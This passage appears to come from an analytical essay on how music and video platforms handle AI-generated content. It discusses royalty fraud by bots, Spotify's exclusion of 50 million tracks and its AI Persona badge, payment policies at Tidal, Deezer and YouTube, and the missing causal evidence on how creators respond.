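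Many of these uploaders also don't need human listeners. Fully AI-generated tracks get 1 to 3% of Deezer's streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In a typical fraud, somebody uploads tracks and has bots play them to collect royalties. Removing a track from recommendations takes away some of its human listeners, but the bots keep playing it.

According to WIPO, fake plays reduce what other musicians receive because a streaming service pays royalties from a limited pool. With a pool of €100 and 1,000 genuine plays, each play earns 10 cents. If bots add 250 plays and the service doesn't catch them, each play earns 8 cents and the fraudster takes €20.

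Music In Africa reports that 8% of all Deezer streams were fraudulent, and AI tracks can account for at most about a tenth to a third of those streams.

### What Spotify's 50 million tracks include

On October 20, 2026, Spotify announced that it had excluded more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations that year. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, points out that Spotify hasn't necessarily deleted them. They can still appear in a search or a listener's own playlist.

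Spotify's total probably includes much more than new AI music. It works out to about 170,000 tracks a day since January, roughly as many as Deezer received daily from all uploaders in April. If the two services receive similar numbers of tracks, Spotify must have counted many older tracks, and probably ordinary spam too.

Spotify also said it had deleted more than 75 million tracks. *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) says both totals cover the past year, but *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Spotify gave no period for the deletions. Spotify had announced the same figure a year earlier, according to *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* (Music Business Worldwide), so the figure doesn't show how many tracks the company has deleted since.

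Spotify uses two rules that give uploaders different incentives. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Spotify identifies slop partly by how often listeners skip or report a track. An uploader can escape this rule by making music that people don't skip, so the rule creates the pressure to improve that supporters of ad blocking hoped for. A 2025 spam filter targets behavior such as mass uploading and tracks that last just over 30 seconds, long enough to earn a royalty.

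The other rule depends on who the artist is. Since September 2026, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on artists whose public identity appears to be AI-generated, and by default it leaves them out of recommendations. Making better songs doesn't remove the badge, but replacing a fake portrait with a drawing might, because the badge covers photorealistic identities. Fortune (2026) describes the kind of case behind the policy, a fake band called the Velvet Sundown, whose makers distributed AI-generated photos of musicians who didn't exist.

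Spotify does not seem to have published upload counts from before and after these changes, so it is unknown whether either rule has changed what people upload.

### Cutting payment

In the earlier hypothetical example, the AI video covered its cost until 99 of 100 viewers had hidden it. If a platform stops paying for such videos, their producers lose all the income at once, no matter how many people watch.

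Few services go that far. Houghton reports that Tidal, a smaller music service, pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks, while Spotify pays its standard royalties on legitimate streams of them. Deezer withholds payment only for streams it considers fraudulent, and Wendel writes that any further step, such as ending payment for AI tracks, needs careful consideration. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Deezer also announced in July 2026 that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months. Deleting unplayed tracks would take little income from uploaders, but it would save Deezer storage.

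In July 2025, YouTube clarified that mass-produced or repetitive videos, which it calls "inauthentic content", can't earn a share of advertising income. Hutchinson describes the effect as a limit on payment for AI-generated rip-offs of other creators' work. The rule concerns how people make videos more than which tools they use, so a carefully made AI video can still earn money. This gives makers some reason to put in more effort, but also a reason to vary their clips just enough to satisfy a reviewer. I know of no published figures on how many channels lost payment or what their owners did next.

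Other platforms have chosen narrower measures. Hutchinson reports that Snapchat will no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed and that X limited payment for AI deepfakes.

Platform-wide measures, such as withdrawing recommendations or payment, affect nearly the whole audience at once and, unlike user filters, don't depend on people finding a setting. They also give makers more reason to leave off the label, since an honest label loses them nearly all their income rather than only the viewers who filter. Platform-wide measures therefore need detection even more than user filters do, and their mistakes do more harm. A user whose filter hides the wrong song can turn the filter off, but a musician whom Spotify wrongly badges loses recommendations to everyone until an appeal succeeds.

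### What musicians disclose

Spotify's two disclosure systems offer some evidence of how producers respond when labels reduce their reach. Artists can add AI Credits to a song to show that they used AI for, say, the lyrics or an instrument. The credits don't appear to reduce a song's reach, and Spotify says it receives tens of thousands of them a day. The AI Persona badge does reduce reach, and Spotify decided not to rely on artists to declare it, so its reviewers also look for AI personas, starting with artists above a certain audience size.

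Artists who admit to being AI personas lose recommendations just like those Spotify catches. The only benefit of admitting it is that listeners who tap the badge can see that the artist disclosed it. I expect few artists to volunteer, but Spotify had not published numbers when it announced the badge. The count of AI Credits also doesn't show how many people left out AI use.

### Why platforms limit AI content and sell AI tools

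Several companies that restrict AI content also encourage people to make it. Spotify is preparing a paid tool that will let subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs, under agreements with Universal Music Group and the music publisher Kobalt. It presents the tool as a new source of income for artists and songwriters who agree to take part, with "consent, credit, and compensation". Spotify says it objects to slop because people use it to divert royalties from authentic artists.

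Spotify's two positions are consistent if the issue is who gets paid. A licensed remix brings in extra subscription money and shares it with the original songwriter, whereas a fraudulent track takes money from the existing pool. But the distinction doesn't help listeners who want to hear less AI music, since a licensed remix is AI music too. Spotify also has a commercial reason to draw this line, because it earns money from the remixes.

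Deezer sells its detection software to other music companies, so it gains when they see AI music as a serious problem, much as PageFair gained from evidence that ad blocking did damage.

Hutchinson thinks platforms overestimated how much their audiences wanted AI features. Instagram, for instance, withdrew an option that let people generate AI images of other users by mentioning their accounts. He expects some platform to eventually ban AI content altogether.

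### Where causal evidence is missing

When a platform labels, filters or demotes AI content, its creators might make less of it, improve it, hide that it was made with AI, or leave. No published study seems to have measured these responses by comparing them with those of similar creators on other platforms. The upload counts have no comparison group, and the randomised trials changed what audiences saw but not producers' income.

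Deezer's new AI music filter might provide a little evidence of how uploaders respond to filtering. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters in November that the filter would launch the following month, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). It will leave in tracks made with some AI assistance, which Lanternier said are harder to detect. That gives uploaders a reason to add a human singer, or a voice that passes for human, and a rise in partly AI tracks after the launch would be a sign that they had responded.

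The change would be hard to see, however. The switch mainly affects searches, because Deezer's recommendations already leave out fully AI-generated tracks. These tracks get perhaps 30 genuine plays in every 10,000, so they have few listeners left to lose. A filter on YouTube or TikTok, where AI videos still reach large audiences, would be a much better test.
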